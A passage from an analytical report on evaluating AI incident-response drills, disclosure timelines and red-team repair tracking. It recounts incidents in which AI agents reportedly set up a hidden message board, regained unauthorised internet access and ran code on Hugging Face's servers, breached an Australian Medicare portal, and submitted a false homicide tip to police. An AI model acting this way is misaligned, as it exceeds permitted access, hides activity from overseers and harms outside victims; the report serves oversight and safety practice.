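| Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | September 10 | 83 |
| Philadelphia police | July 18 | October 7 | 81 |

The response to the Hugging Face incident started badly. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and had rebuilt the server by July 8, but the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board. The agents regained internet access the day the server was rebuilt, and on July 11 they ran code on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on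 July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, its staff linked it to the intrusion on July 20, and by July 21 they had told Hugging Face and the public.

This response looks good or terrible depending on which interval is measured. OpenAI disclosed the connection one day after making it, but took eight days to notice suspicious activity after the agents had begun running code on another company's servers. About seven weeks passed between the first sighting in May and the alert. Measuring from the broken server's outage to its rebuild would have shown a successful four-day repair, even though the agents were back online the same day. Organizers can avoid that mistake by measuring until the misbehaviour ends and checking that it has not resumed.

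For each real incident, a company should also record whether its own monitors, its own staff or an outsider raised the alarm, because an outsider's warning is little evidence that the company could detect the next incident itself. In one case, according to a Reuters report cited by Axios, OpenAI did not realize what its agent had done until after someone had notified the FBI.

OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors, had they been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Planting a type of violation that the monitors' designers had not studied would be a harder test.

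The Medicare case better illustrates slow notification. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On September 10, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

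Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had waited nearly three months to disclose the breach. That is correct counting from the breach itself, but a company cannot report a breach it has not found. Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the event, and at least 29 passed between the documentation and the email. Better monitoring would shorten the first period. The second is hard to excuse, and a notification drill could shorten it.

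The 36 hours in the inbox show why notification time should be measured up to when a person has read the message. In a drill, a company could ask a partner organization to take part, give its own staff only the partner's name, and time how long they take to get a reply from someone who can act.

In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press that a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. These two dates don't show whether Anthropic was slow to notice the tip or slow to report it, so a company that recorded only the total delay would not know whether to practise noticing or reporting.

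### Targets for disclosure

In September 2026, OpenAI announced targets for telling the public about misbehaving models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can take the case to senior leaders.

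Unusually, these targets are specific enough to score. But complex cases involving third parties will generally go on a slower track, and all three incidents above involved them. OpenAI could therefore meet both targets every time without warning the next victim in Services Australia's position any sooner. Telling the public is also separate from telling the victim, who usually needs to know sooner.

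The start of the count matters as much as its length. A company that counts from the day reviewers assign a case to a track will report shorter times than one that counts from the day an employee first flagged it. (Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the deadlines run from the moment the provider becomes aware.)

The clock may never start if an organization doesn't treat a case as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* contrasts the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI handled as a security incident, with another case that didn't follow the same process because it looked to the company like a research finding. To test how organizations classify such cases, exercise organizers could give the same ambiguous case to several reviewers working separately, and record how long each takes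 to classify it and how often they agree.

### Drills that never finish

Drills that end without a halt are the most likely to be left out of the results. Suppose a company holds six halt drills and ends each one after an hour if the run is still going. Five teams halt the run, after 12, 18, 25, 31 and 44 minutes. The sixth does not halt it within the hour.

Three of the six teams met a 30-minute limit, so the success rate is 50 per cent. The sixth drill had the worst result and has no halting time to enter in the spreadsheet. If the organizers leave it out for that reason, the rate rises to three out of five, or 60 per cent.

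Averages make the teams look even better. The five completed drills took 26 minutes on average, which suggests that the teams are comfortably within the limit. Counting the sixth, unfinished drill as exactly 60 minutes raises the average to nearly 32, and the true figure is higher by an unknown amount. The median is safer because it is the same however long the sixth team would have taken. With six drills, it is halfway between the third and fourth times, at 28 minutes. But it still doesn't show that half of the teams were late, so the share halted in time should be the main outcome.

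These figures also show why organizers need to fix the pass mark beforehand. Five of the six teams would have passed with a limit of 45 minutes, and anyone who looked at the times first could find a plausible reason for choosing that limit.

Suppose the organizers cut a seventh team's drill short after 20 minutes because of a real incident. That team has neither met the time limit nor missed it. Counting it as a failure gives a success rate of 43 per cent (3 of 7), and counting it as a success gives 57 per cent (4 of 7).

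The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, includes the interrupted team's 20 minutes without guessing what it would have done afterwards. Each time a team halts, the method takes the share of teams still being observed that did not halt, then multiplies these shares together. Six of seven teams continued past the halt at 12 minutes, five of six past the one at 18, and, after the interrupted team left at 20, three of four past the one at 25. The product is 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4, or 54 per cent, so the estimated share halted within 30 minutes is 46 per cent. The method assumes that the interruption was unrelated to how the team was doing. If a facilitator ended the drill because the team was floundering, the team should be counted as a failure.

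Six drills are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. With three successes out of six, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 88 per cent.

### The right first step

Long before anyone can halt a run, someone has to act on an odd observation. The people who saw the message board in May were not the people who ran the response in July, so a useful outcome for staff outside the on-call team is the share who take the right first step. The organizers have to define that step narrowly. "Responds appropriately" is too loose, but they can check a log to confirm that someone "files a report in the incident system within one working day".

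Suppose an exercise gives each of 40 researchers a planted record in which a model appears to be using someone else's password. Twenty-two file a report, six mention it to a colleague and 12 do nothing. The success rate is 55 per cent (22 of 40), not the 79 per cent an evaluator would get by dividing by only the 28 who reacted. Some of the 12 may never have opened the record, and it is worth finding out how many, but they still belong in the denominator if the company's safety depends on people reading these records.

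It makes sense to score reporting by individual, because each person who spots a problem can raise it alone. Halting a run is usually a team's job, so if three engineers receive a page and one stops the run in eight minutes, the other two have not failed.

### Whether the decision was right

Speed is worth measuring only alongside the quality of the decision. A team that halted every run as soon as an alarm sounded would respond quickly but would soon be unable to train anything. A team that dismissed every alarm as false within a minute would also look fast if the clock stopped whenever someone resolved the alert. Wrongly clearing a dangerous run should therefore count as a failure, however fast it was, just like a drill that never finished.

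Mock alerts can test judgment only if some of them concern harmless runs. Suppose half of a company's mock alerts do, and the records contain enough evidence to show that those runs are harmless. Before a drill, engineers halt 70 per cent of the dangerous runs and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Afterwards they halt 90 per cent and 30 per cent. An evaluator who counted only the dangerous runs would report a gain of 20 percentage points. But the share of harmless runs halted rose by the same amount, so the engineers have become readier to halt runs without getting better at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones.

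That could still be a good trade, depending on how often alerts are genuine and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If 2 of every 100 top-priority alerts are genuine, the drill leads to 0.4 more dangerous runs and 19.6 more harmless runs being halted for every 100 alerts, or 49 needless halts for each additional dangerous run stopped. A company should be pleased with the drill if it thinks an unstopped dangerous run is more than 49 times as harmful as a needless halt. Otherwise, it should add practice in reading the evidence.

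Some harmless runs cannot be cleared within 30 minutes. Under OpenAI's rule, doubt is a reason to pause, so a team is right to halt such a run even if an investigation later finds nothing wrong. Evaluators should therefore judge a halt by what the team could have known at the time. Before the drill, two or three experienced people who will not take part should read the evidence for each mock alert and record whether a competent team could clear it within 30 minutes. Evaluators should count a halt as needless only if these reviewers judged that the alert could be cleared in that time.

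### Why incidents alone are not enough

Companies should count serious incidents, because reducing them is the best result an exercise could have, but these incidents are too rare to be the only outcome measured. Suppose a programme of exercises cuts a company's serious incidents from two a year to one. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the company would need about 23 years of records before the programme and another 23 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Its models and monitors would change greatly over that time.

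Mock alerts give results much sooner. If the programme raised the share of timely halts from 50 to 80 per cent, about 40 alerts with the programme and 40 without it would give the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and the six cases it disclosed in September 2026 went back as far as the previous October, according to Fried and Sabin. Better searches find more incidents, so the number a company reports may rise even as it becomes safer, and will drop to zero if it stops looking.

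Real incidents are most useful as a check on the drills. A company that measures the same five time intervals in both can see whether its engineers respond to real alarms as quickly as to mock ones. If a team takes 15 minutes to respond in drills but two hours in real incidents, it has probably learned to recognize drills.

### When people are rewarded for the number

OpenAI illustrates a common failure of AI training with a boat-racing game. The agent earned rewards for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to hit the same ones repeatedly instead of finishing the race. People respond to incentives in much the same way. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

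This can happen without anyone cheating. An engineer whose bonus depends on clearing alerts within 30 minutes will find evidence that an alert is a false alarm a little more convincing at minute 28. The usual remedy is to pair each measure with a second one that gets worse if people take the shortcut.

| Measure | How the number could improve without any gain in safety | Second measure to report beside it |
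|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Engineers clear alerts too readily | Share of cleared alerts that an independent reviewer would also clear |
| Share of top-priority alerts handled within 30 minutes | Staff give fewer alerts top priority | Serious cases in a random sample of lower-priority alerts |
| Share of dangerous runs halted | Engineers halt everything | Share of clearable harmless runs halted |
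| Business days to disclosure | Reviewers put more cases on the slower track | Days from event to disclosure for every case, including those still open |
| Number of incidents | Staff stop looking | Share of planted violations that someone finds |

Pairing two measures makes them harder to game, but a determined manager could still game both. Lowering the stakes also helps, because an engineer who expects a slow time to count against a promotion has a good reason to find out when the next drill is. A company that includes safety responsibility in performance reviews, as OpenAI does, could credit engineers for taking part in drills and reporting what went wrong, while keeping their individual times out of the review.

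## Setting up a comparison that can show an effect

A company with good measures of how its teams respond still has to work out how they would have responded without the exercise. The most trustworthy way is to choose at random who does the exercise, and the least trustworthy is a simple before-and-after comparison. The company has to choose its design before the first session, because it can't randomize once every team has had the drill.

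### Randomizing people

Randomizing individuals suits skills that people use alone. A developer that wants its researchers to report odd model behaviour could put 400 names in random order, train the first 200, and later send all 400 the same planted records.

The main threat to the comparison is that the groups talk to each other. If trained researchers tell those in the control group what to look for, the control group improves too, and the training appears less effective than it was. Hemming and Taljaard (2023) point out in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* that this error at least has a predictable direction. If a quarter of the control group learns everything the training taught, a true gain of 16 percentage points will look like 12.

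Staff may also warn one another about the test. In *Simulated Stress* (2024), Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues studied a manufacturer that sent unannounced phishing emails to more than 16,000 employees over three days. Four of the 21 employees they interviewed had heard about the campaign from colleagues. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long study that took precautions against this. The researchers divided staff at random into 30 groups to make warnings within a department less likely, varied the timing of the emails, and never sent anyone the same email twice. They also tested everyone before training began.

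A developer has to choose at random which engineers get the training. If it trained only those who failed a probe, the trained and untrained groups would already differ before the training began. The university that Hydari and colleagues studied had this problem, because only people who clicked saw the training page.

### Randomizing teams

A company testing a shutdown drill usually has to randomize whole teams, because an on-call team halts a run together. Randomizing by team also keeps most conversations within either the drill group or the comparison group.

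The disadvantage is that the company needs more people. Teammates share a manager and habits, so their results resemble one another, and the twentieth person on a team adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of an outcome's total variation that lies between teams rather than within them. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) puts typical values at 0.01 to 0.10 for training delivered by site or teaching programme. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a wider range, 0 to 0.20.

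The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance between teammates increases the number of people a trial needs. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people per team and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With 20 people per team and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so a trial with 400 people is about as precise as one that randomizes 205 people individually.

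Adding teams helps more than making each team bigger. At the same correlation, a team of 20 provides about as much information as 10 independent people, a team of 40 provides about as much as 14, and no team can provide more than 20 would, however large it is. Doubling the number of teams doubles the information. A company should therefore randomize the smallest units that work together, such as on-call rotations instead of offices.

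For skills that people use alone, randomizing individuals can be the better choice even if some of them pass the lesson on to the control group. If 28 per cent of the control group learned the whole lesson second-hand, the trial would need about 1.9 times as many people to detect the weakened effect (1 / 0.72²), which is about the same increase as for randomizing teams of 20. If a smaller share learned it, randomizing individuals would require fewer people than randomizing those teams, although it would still understate the effect.

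The company should fix each team's membership before randomly choosing which teams get the drill, because managers can bias the trial by moving keen engineers onto those teams afterwards. The people who score the responses should not know which teams had the drill. The company should also keep the drill the same throughout the trial. Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) note in *How to study improvement interventions* that most trial methods assume a fixed programme, whereas organizations tend to adapt such programmes as they learn.

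### Rolling out the drill in random order

A company with only a few trainers may not be able to drill six teams at once. It can put the teams in random order and train two a month until all six have had the drill. This is a stepped-wedge design, which the Scottish maternity trial also used. Managers may accept it more readily than a permanent control group because every team gets the training.

New tools are the main threat because, as in the Scottish trial, most of the results from trained teams come late in the study.

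A hypothetical study follows 12 teams for seven months. No team has had the drill in month 1, and two teams take it at the start of each later month. All 12 teams get a new stopping tool at the start of month 5. Trained teams therefore have the tool for 30 of their 42 team-months, and untrained teams for 6 of their 42. If the tool raises the rate of timely halts by 20 percentage points and the drill has no effect, the drill will still appear to raise it by about 11 points in a comparison of the raw averages.

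The evaluator can avoid this by comparing trained and untrained teams within the same month, which *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls a "vertical" approach. Month 7 then can't be used, because no untrained teams are left. Leaving out the first weeks after each drill, while teams are still putting the lesson into practice, also helps.

A waiting list is often simpler. The company drills six randomly chosen teams now and the other six at the end, and measures all 12 at the same time in between. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Hemming and Taljaard (2020) generally prefer this design where it is feasible, and argue that managers who would accept a random order might accept it too. A stepped wedge makes most sense when a shortage of trainers forces a gradual roll-out. According to *Five questions*, delaying a programme mainly to measure its effect is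 ethical only if people genuinely doubt that it works. Drills in hospitals have had mixed results, so it is reasonable to doubt whether shutdown drills work.

### Measuring for a long time before and after

When a change affects everyone at once, such as when a company introduces a new shutdown rule and drills all its staff in the same week, there is no control group. The company can still take regular measurements for a long time before and after the change, a design researchers call an interrupted time series.

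*The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* explains the usual analysis, which fits one straight line to the results before the change and another to the results after it. In symbols:

outcome = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the change

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and "months since the change" is 0 until the change happens. c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. Neighbouring months tend to have similar results, so the analysis has to allow for this similarity.

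Fitting separate lines to the results before and after a drill matters because many results were already improving. If a team's average decision time falls by a minute a month, from 40 minutes in month 1 to 25 in month 16, the average for the last eight months will be eight minutes lower than for the first eight. A useless drill at the halfway point would appear to have saved eight minutes, but the two lines would show no jump and no change in slope. *Environmental changes to reduce self-harm on an adolescent inpatient psychiatric ward* reports that self-harm had already been falling for two years before the hospital altered the ward, and it found no significant reduction due to the alterations.

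*Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents* gives a common rule of thumb of at least eight measurements both before and after the change. With monthly probes that takes 16 months, a long time for an AI company to go without another important change to its tools.

A new tool that arrives in the same month as the drill is the greatest danger, because the lines cannot show which of them caused a change. To help identify the cause, the company can also track a measure that depends mostly on the software, such as the time from decision to halt. If that time drops in the same month as the engineers' decision time, the company should suspect that new software caused at least part of the improvement.

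### Simple before-and-after comparisons

The weakest design takes one measurement before the exercise and one after it. New tools or an easier second test could explain any improvement, and people may try harder once they know someone is timing them.

Results also tend to improve after an unusually bad spell, as may have happened at the veterans' hospitals. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 20 teams each have a 70 per cent chance of halting any dangerous run in time. The company sends each team ten mock alerts, then drills the teams that halt five runs or fewer. On average, three teams will score that low through bad luck alone, with an average success rate of 46 per cent. In the next round they will average 70 per cent, an improvement of 24 percentage points, even if the drill taught them nothing.

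The same thing can happen to a company that starts its drills after a frightening incident. A long series of measurements offers some protection because the bad spell stands out from the earlier results. In a short series, however, one terrible month just before the drill can tilt the whole trend line, so *Design, implementation, and evaluation of a knowledge translation intervention* goes too far in calling a time series immune to regression to the mean.

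If a company cannot randomize which teams do the drill, it should at least also measure any teams that don't do it. Portela and colleagues warn against choosing comparison groups by superficial features such as size. Teams with similar earlier results and similar kinds of alarm make a better match.

Each company has only one set of leaders, so the executives who, according to Curi, were working through disaster scenarios in October 2026 had no comparison team. Such a company could randomize procedures instead of people. It could list eight things its leaders might have to do, such as cutting off a model or warning victims, rehearse four chosen by lot, and test all eight some months later. Practising one procedure may help with the others, so this design would probably understate the benefit of rehearsing.

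### Running an unannounced probe

Unannounced drills are most useful for measuring behaviour. *GENESISS 2*, a review of drills held in real hospital workplaces, found that they are better suited than announced ones to measuring response times and seeing who takes the lead. They may be no better for finding faults. *IN SITU* (Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 announced and 5 unannounced drills in a Canadian emergency department, and both kinds revealed about one hidden safety problem per drill.

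A company should write its pool of scenarios before the trial starts and test them on experienced people who will not take part. It can then sort the scenarios by difficulty and draw from each level at random, so that nobody can save the easy ones for the end.

Without this sorting, randomly drawn sets of scenarios can differ in difficulty by chance. Suppose teams halt 80 per cent of runs in the easy half of a large pool and 40 per cent in the hard half. If the organizers draw four scenarios for the first round and four for the second, the expected halt rates of the two sets will differ by about 11 percentage points on average. Judgments of difficulty can also be wrong, as the phishing trials showed. The safest course is to give each scenario to equal numbers of drilled and undrilled teams in the same week, much as UC San Diego Health did with its lures.

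Very few people should know the date of the probe, including the organizer, a controller with the authority to end it, and whoever runs the systems it will touch. The on-call team's manager should not know, because they might quietly put the best engineer on shift.

The organizers also need written conditions for cancelling. Truchot and colleagues used such conditions and cancelled four of nine planned unannounced drills, compared with four of 17 announced ones. They cancelled two of the unannounced drills because the department was short of nurses, and two because exhausted nurses refused to take part. These were good reasons, but a company that cancels whenever people are busy will learn only how they respond on quiet days. It should apply the same conditions to both groups, reschedule each cancelled probe for a similar shift, and report how many it cancelled.

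Even a well-run probe can disrupt real work. After the unannounced hospital drills, an average of 8.4 patients left without being seen, compared with 4.3 after the announced ones. Five drills are too few to show whether surprise was the cause, but an AI company should still choose a training run it could lose without serious harm. Engineers should treat every alarm as real until the controller tells them otherwise. The controller should end the probe if a real alert arrives, or if someone is about to call the police, contact a customer or do anything else that is hard to undo.

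Afterwards, someone has to remove everything the organizers planted. *Simulation in the clinical setting* warns that dummy medication can remain on a ward after a hospital drill. An AI company could leave behind a working password or a gap in a network filter.

A probe about a month after the exercise shows whether people use what they learned, and another after about six months shows whether the effect has faded. Each probe also gives people a little practice, so both groups should get the same number. The comparison then shows how much the drill adds when people also get probes, which may be less than it would add without them.

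### Whether surprise tests damage trust

These tests deceive the people who take them. Google's *On fire drills and phishing tests* (2024) compares simulated phishing to the surprise evacuation tests of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, which were more likely to injure people than to improve their chances in a fire. Google argues that employees feel tricked and lose trust in the security team, which needs their help in a real attack. The tests have also swamped its incident responders with thousands of needless reports.

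Google proposes a "phishing fire drill", an email labeled as a drill, with a request to report it. The company would time the first report and count the reports after 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours. This is a sensible way to teach people how to report, but it cannot show whether they would notice a real attack, because the email is already labeled.

A more serious worry is that people will hide mistakes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Phishing attacks* that employees who fear for their jobs will not report mistakes. Researchers who expect blame for missing a planted record have a similar reason to keep quiet when they overlook a real one.

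The evidence that tests upset people is mixed. Schöps and colleagues surveyed 408 employees straight after they clicked on or reported a simulated phishing email. Those who clicked rated their stress at 5.4 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for those who reported it, and were less confident about spotting the next one. But the clickers were about as stressed as on their average working day (5.5), while the reporters were less stressed than usual (4.8). The gap may therefore reflect more relief among those who reported the email than distress among those who clicked. About 84 per cent of those who answered an open question about the campaign thought it was effective. However, only 5 per cent of the employees who clicked or reported completed the survey, and the angriest may have ignored it.

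Hospital studies are similarly divided. *Design of simulation-based medical education* cites one in which about a third of staff found unannounced drills stressful and unpleasant, even though they knew some would take place during that period. *GENESISS 2* cites another that found no significant difference in reported stress between staff given no warning and staff given an hour's notice.

Defenders of surprise tests can reply that the harm depends largely on how an organization treats people who fail. In an experiment, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, compared three responses to falling for a simulated phishing email: a brief training message, a compulsory course, and the loss of a performance payment. All three made people less likely to fall for phishing. The course and the lost payment also made people more anxious and seemed less fair to them, while the brief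 message had neither drawback. Yet more than 90 per cent of the organizations in CREST's survey of security awareness professionals used sanctions.

This reply is persuasive about punishment, but CREST did not measure whether people went on to report real attacks. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the company's tests, which is reassuring. But every employee received the tests, so the trial cannot show whether staff would have reported more without them.

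A company can tell staff that it runs probes but keep the dates secret. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* describes a hospital that sent staff monthly emails saying that there would be unannounced drills. The organizers explained that participation was voluntary and that they were testing the system and the team, not individuals, and they held a debrief right after each drill. Regular reminders are better than a single consent form because, as *Simulation-based education* points out, people may feel betrayed by a test they agreed to months earlier. A company should also count the genuine concerns that staff raise each month, and suspend the probes if that number falls sharply and nothing else explains it.

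### What a dozen teams can show

Most AI companies have few teams to randomize, and standard statistical methods can overstate certainty when samples are small. A permutation test avoids this problem by comparing the observed difference between groups with the differences that other possible random assignments would have produced if the exercise had no effect.

Suppose a company picks six of its 12 teams at random for a drill, which it can do in 924 ways, and then sends every team six alerts about dangerous runs. The drilled teams halt 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 of the runs in time, for a total of 30. The others halt 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 20. If the drill had no effect, each team would have had the same score in either group, so the evaluator can count how many of the 924 possible draws would have given the drilled group at least 30 halts. There are 15, so the one-sided p-value, the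 probability of a result at least this favourable from the draw alone, is 15/924, or 0.016.

The smallest p-value a trial can produce depends on the number of possible draws.

| Teams in the trial, half of them drilled | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 924 | 0.001 |

With four teams, even a perfect result would not be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Hemming and Taljaard give eight teams as the minimum for the two-sided test, which is stricter because it also counts equally large differences in the other direction.

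Evaluators sometimes restrict the draw to make the groups more alike. The test must then count only the allowed draws. Sorting 12 teams into six similar pairs and drilling one team from each pair leaves only 64 possible draws, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.016.

A trial that can produce a small p-value may still be likely to miss a useful effect. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that a trial that randomizes individuals needs about 167 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent with a two-sided test. The design effect of 1.95 raises that to 326 people, or 17 teams of 20, in each group. A trial with six teams in each group would miss such an improvement more often than not.

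A run of successful drills, like a run of successful automated shutdown tests, only limits how high the true failure rate can be. After 20 drills without a failure, that rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, or one in seven (the 95 per cent upper bound). If one of the 20 drills had failed, the bound would be about 22 per cent. Both figures are valid only if the drills are independent, and 20 successes by one team would be little evidence of how other teams would perform.

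### A plan for a mid-sized company

A company with 72 on-call engineers in 12 teams of six might want to know whether a half-day shutdown drill makes teams more likely, over the following six months, to halt dangerous runs within 30 minutes of being paged.

The company first sends every team four probes. It splits the teams into the six with the best results and the six with the worst, then draws three from each half for the drill. There are 400 possible draws. The other six teams go on a waiting list.

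| Month | Drilled teams | Waiting teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Four probes each | Four probes each |
| 3 | Half-day drill | Normal work |
| 4–5 | Six probes each | Six probes each |
| 8–9 | Six probes each | Six probes each |
| 10 | Decision on whether to repeat the drill | Drill, if the results justify it |

Each set of six probes includes four about dangerous runs and two about harmless runs that a competent team could clear in time. Every scenario goes to equal numbers of drilled and waiting teams in the same week, and no team sees the same scenario twice. If each probe takes two engineers 45 minutes, the 192 probes will take 288 hours of staff time, twice as much as the drill.

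For each team, the evaluator calculates the share of the eight dangerous runs after month 3 that the team halted in time, counting unfinished probes as failures. The main result is the average for the drilled teams minus the average for the waiting teams. The evaluator tests this difference with a permutation test over the 400 possible draws. A one-sided test is reasonable because only an improvement would persuade the company to keep the drill.

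Each group faces 48 dangerous runs. If results within a team have a correlation of 0.05, these runs provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. That gives the company about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent, but a much smaller chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent. Comparing months 4–5 with months 8–9 could show that a large benefit had collapsed, but could not measure a gradual decline. If the benefit has collapsed, the company should try drilling more often.

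Before month 1, the company writes down that it will drop the drill if the drilled teams' rate of timely halts leads by less than 10 percentage points. It also sets a limit on extra halts of harmless runs, and will redesign the drill if the increase exceeds that limit. Under the 10-point rule, the company would drop a useless drill about 80 per cent of the time, and a drill that raised timely halts from 50 to 80 per cent about 3 per cent of the time. It would also drop a drill with a true benefit of 15 points about a third of the time, and could reduce that risk only by adding teams or probes.

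## Checking whether findings are repaired

A company could use the 12-team trial to learn whether its shutdown drill changed what engineers do. The probes would probably also expose faults that training can't fix, such as a stop control that doesn't work on some machines. Organizations often fail to repair the faults an exercise exposes. In two well-documented cases, officials had rehearsed something close to the disaster that followed.

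### From a finding to a lasting repair

A finding is a weakness that an exercise exposes. Someone then has to turn it into a corrective action, a specific repair with an owner and a deadline. Nobody could say when "Make shutdowns more reliable" was finished, so the action should be something people can check, such as "By October 15, the head of infrastructure will make the automatic stop work even when the job scheduler is down." After engineers make the repair, testers run a retest, which repeats the failed test to see whether the weakness is gone. The company then watches for recurrence, the return of the same kind of fault.

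The process can fail at any of these steps. The owner may change jobs, the repair may not work, or a software update six months later may undo it. The company therefore needs a measure for each step, and another for any larger decision that the exercise changed.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share closed on time, weighted by severity | Total weight of the actions closed by their deadline, divided by the total weight of all actions due | Owners move deadlines or downgrade severe findings |
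| Median time to repair | Middle value of the days from finding to working repair, treating open actions as slower than any closed one | Evaluators leave out the open actions |
| Retest pass rate | Repairs that pass their first retest, divided by repairs retested | Testers retest only the easy repairs |
| Return rate | Kinds of fault that come back within a year of passing a retest, divided by kinds that passed | Testers search less hard the second time |
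| Decisions changed | Decisions that differ from what leaders wrote down before the exercise | Leaders credit the exercise with a choice they had already made |

The return rate depends heavily on what the company counts as the same kind of fault, so the company should decide this before the exercise. If all gaps in network filtering count as one kind, a gap in a second filter is a return, but if each filter counts separately, the company may never record a return.

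Checking whether a red-team exercise changed a release decision requires a written record of the original plan. Before the exercise, the people in charge of the release could write down the planned date, the planned safeguards and anything that would make them change either. Without that record, they can easily come to believe that they had always been worried, or that the exercise convinced them.

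### When 80 per cent closed is a bad result

Suppose a red team gives a company 20 findings, of which 12 are minor, four moderate and four severe. The company writes a corrective action for each and weights it 1, 3 or 10 by severity. After 90 days, engineers have closed all 12 minor actions on time and all four moderate ones, two of them late. The four severe actions are overdue because they require rebuilding a network that many training runs share. Testers have retested 10 of the 16 repairs, and eight passed.

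| What the company counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions closed | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Actions closed on time | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Actions closed on time, weighted by severity | 18 of 64 | 28% |
| Findings with a repair that passed a retest | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Severe actions closed | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The company could truthfully tell its board that it had closed 80 per cent of the actions, even though an attacker could still use all four of the worst weaknesses. This is probably common, because people tend to finish the easy jobs first and severe weaknesses often take the most work to fix.

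The weights are a matter of judgment. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the weighted share would be 44 per cent (16 of 36) instead of 28 per cent. A company should therefore choose the weights before it sees the findings, and always report severe findings separately.

The median time to repair can also hide severe findings that stay open. If the tenth and eleventh fastest repairs took 20 and 22 days, the median for all 20 findings is 21 days, and it would still be 21 days if the severe ones stayed open for years. The median for the severe findings alone is already more than 90 days.

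Managers can easily improve their numbers by extending a deadline, splitting one simple repair into five actions, or replacing "close the gap" with "review the options for closing the gap". To prevent this, someone who doesn't own the repair should rate the finding's severity, the original deadline should stay on the record, and an action should close only when the repair passes its retest.

A senior leader may reasonably accept a small risk instead of repairing the weakness if the repair would take months, provided that the leader signs a statement of the reasons. The company should count accepted risks separately from repairs. Otherwise, it could report a 100 per cent repair rate without repairing anything.

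### What a retest has to cover

Testers need to repeat a failed test more than once to check a repair, because an AI model may respond differently each time. Suppose a trick made a model ignore its restrictions in 30 per cent of attempts. A single retest would pass 70 per cent of the time even if nobody had repaired anything. Nine clean attempts in a row would be fairly convincing, because the chance of that without a repair is 4 per cent (0.7⁹). If the trick had worked in 2 per cent of attempts, testers would need 149 clean attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

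Engineers may also block the exact example in the red team's report without fixing the underlying weakness. To check for this, the red team could write 20 versions of the attack, give the engineers 10 and withhold the other 10. If the repaired model resists all 10 versions the engineers saw but fails on six of the withheld ones, the engineers have blocked the examples without fixing the weakness.

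The retest should also check whether the repair broke anything else. A stricter network filter might stop a model from reaching the internet but also stop the monitoring system from receiving its logs. Rebuilding the network later may also undo a repair, so testers should repeat important retests after any large change to the system.

### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials in Louisiana held an exercise based on an imaginary hurricane called Pam, a slow-moving Category 3 storm that struck New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed more than a thousand people.

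*Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the US Senate committee's report on the response, concluded that the scenario had foreshadowed most of the real storm's effects. The exercise was supposed to produce a plan, and officials began to receive drafts in early 2005, but these were incomplete when Katrina hit. Some officials still used ideas from the drafts, with some success in critical parts of the response. Many of the exercise's other warnings had little or no influence.

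Counting only finished plans would leave out the drafts, which evidently helped. For long repairs, it is therefore worth recording what people can already use as well as what they have finished. The timing also mattered. Efforts to get federal money for such a plan began in 1999, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency provided none for nearly five years. Holding the same exercise in 2000 would have given officials five years to complete the plan instead of one. Even a complete plan would not have kept the levees from failing, so it is hard to say how many lives it would have saved.

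### Exercise Cygnus

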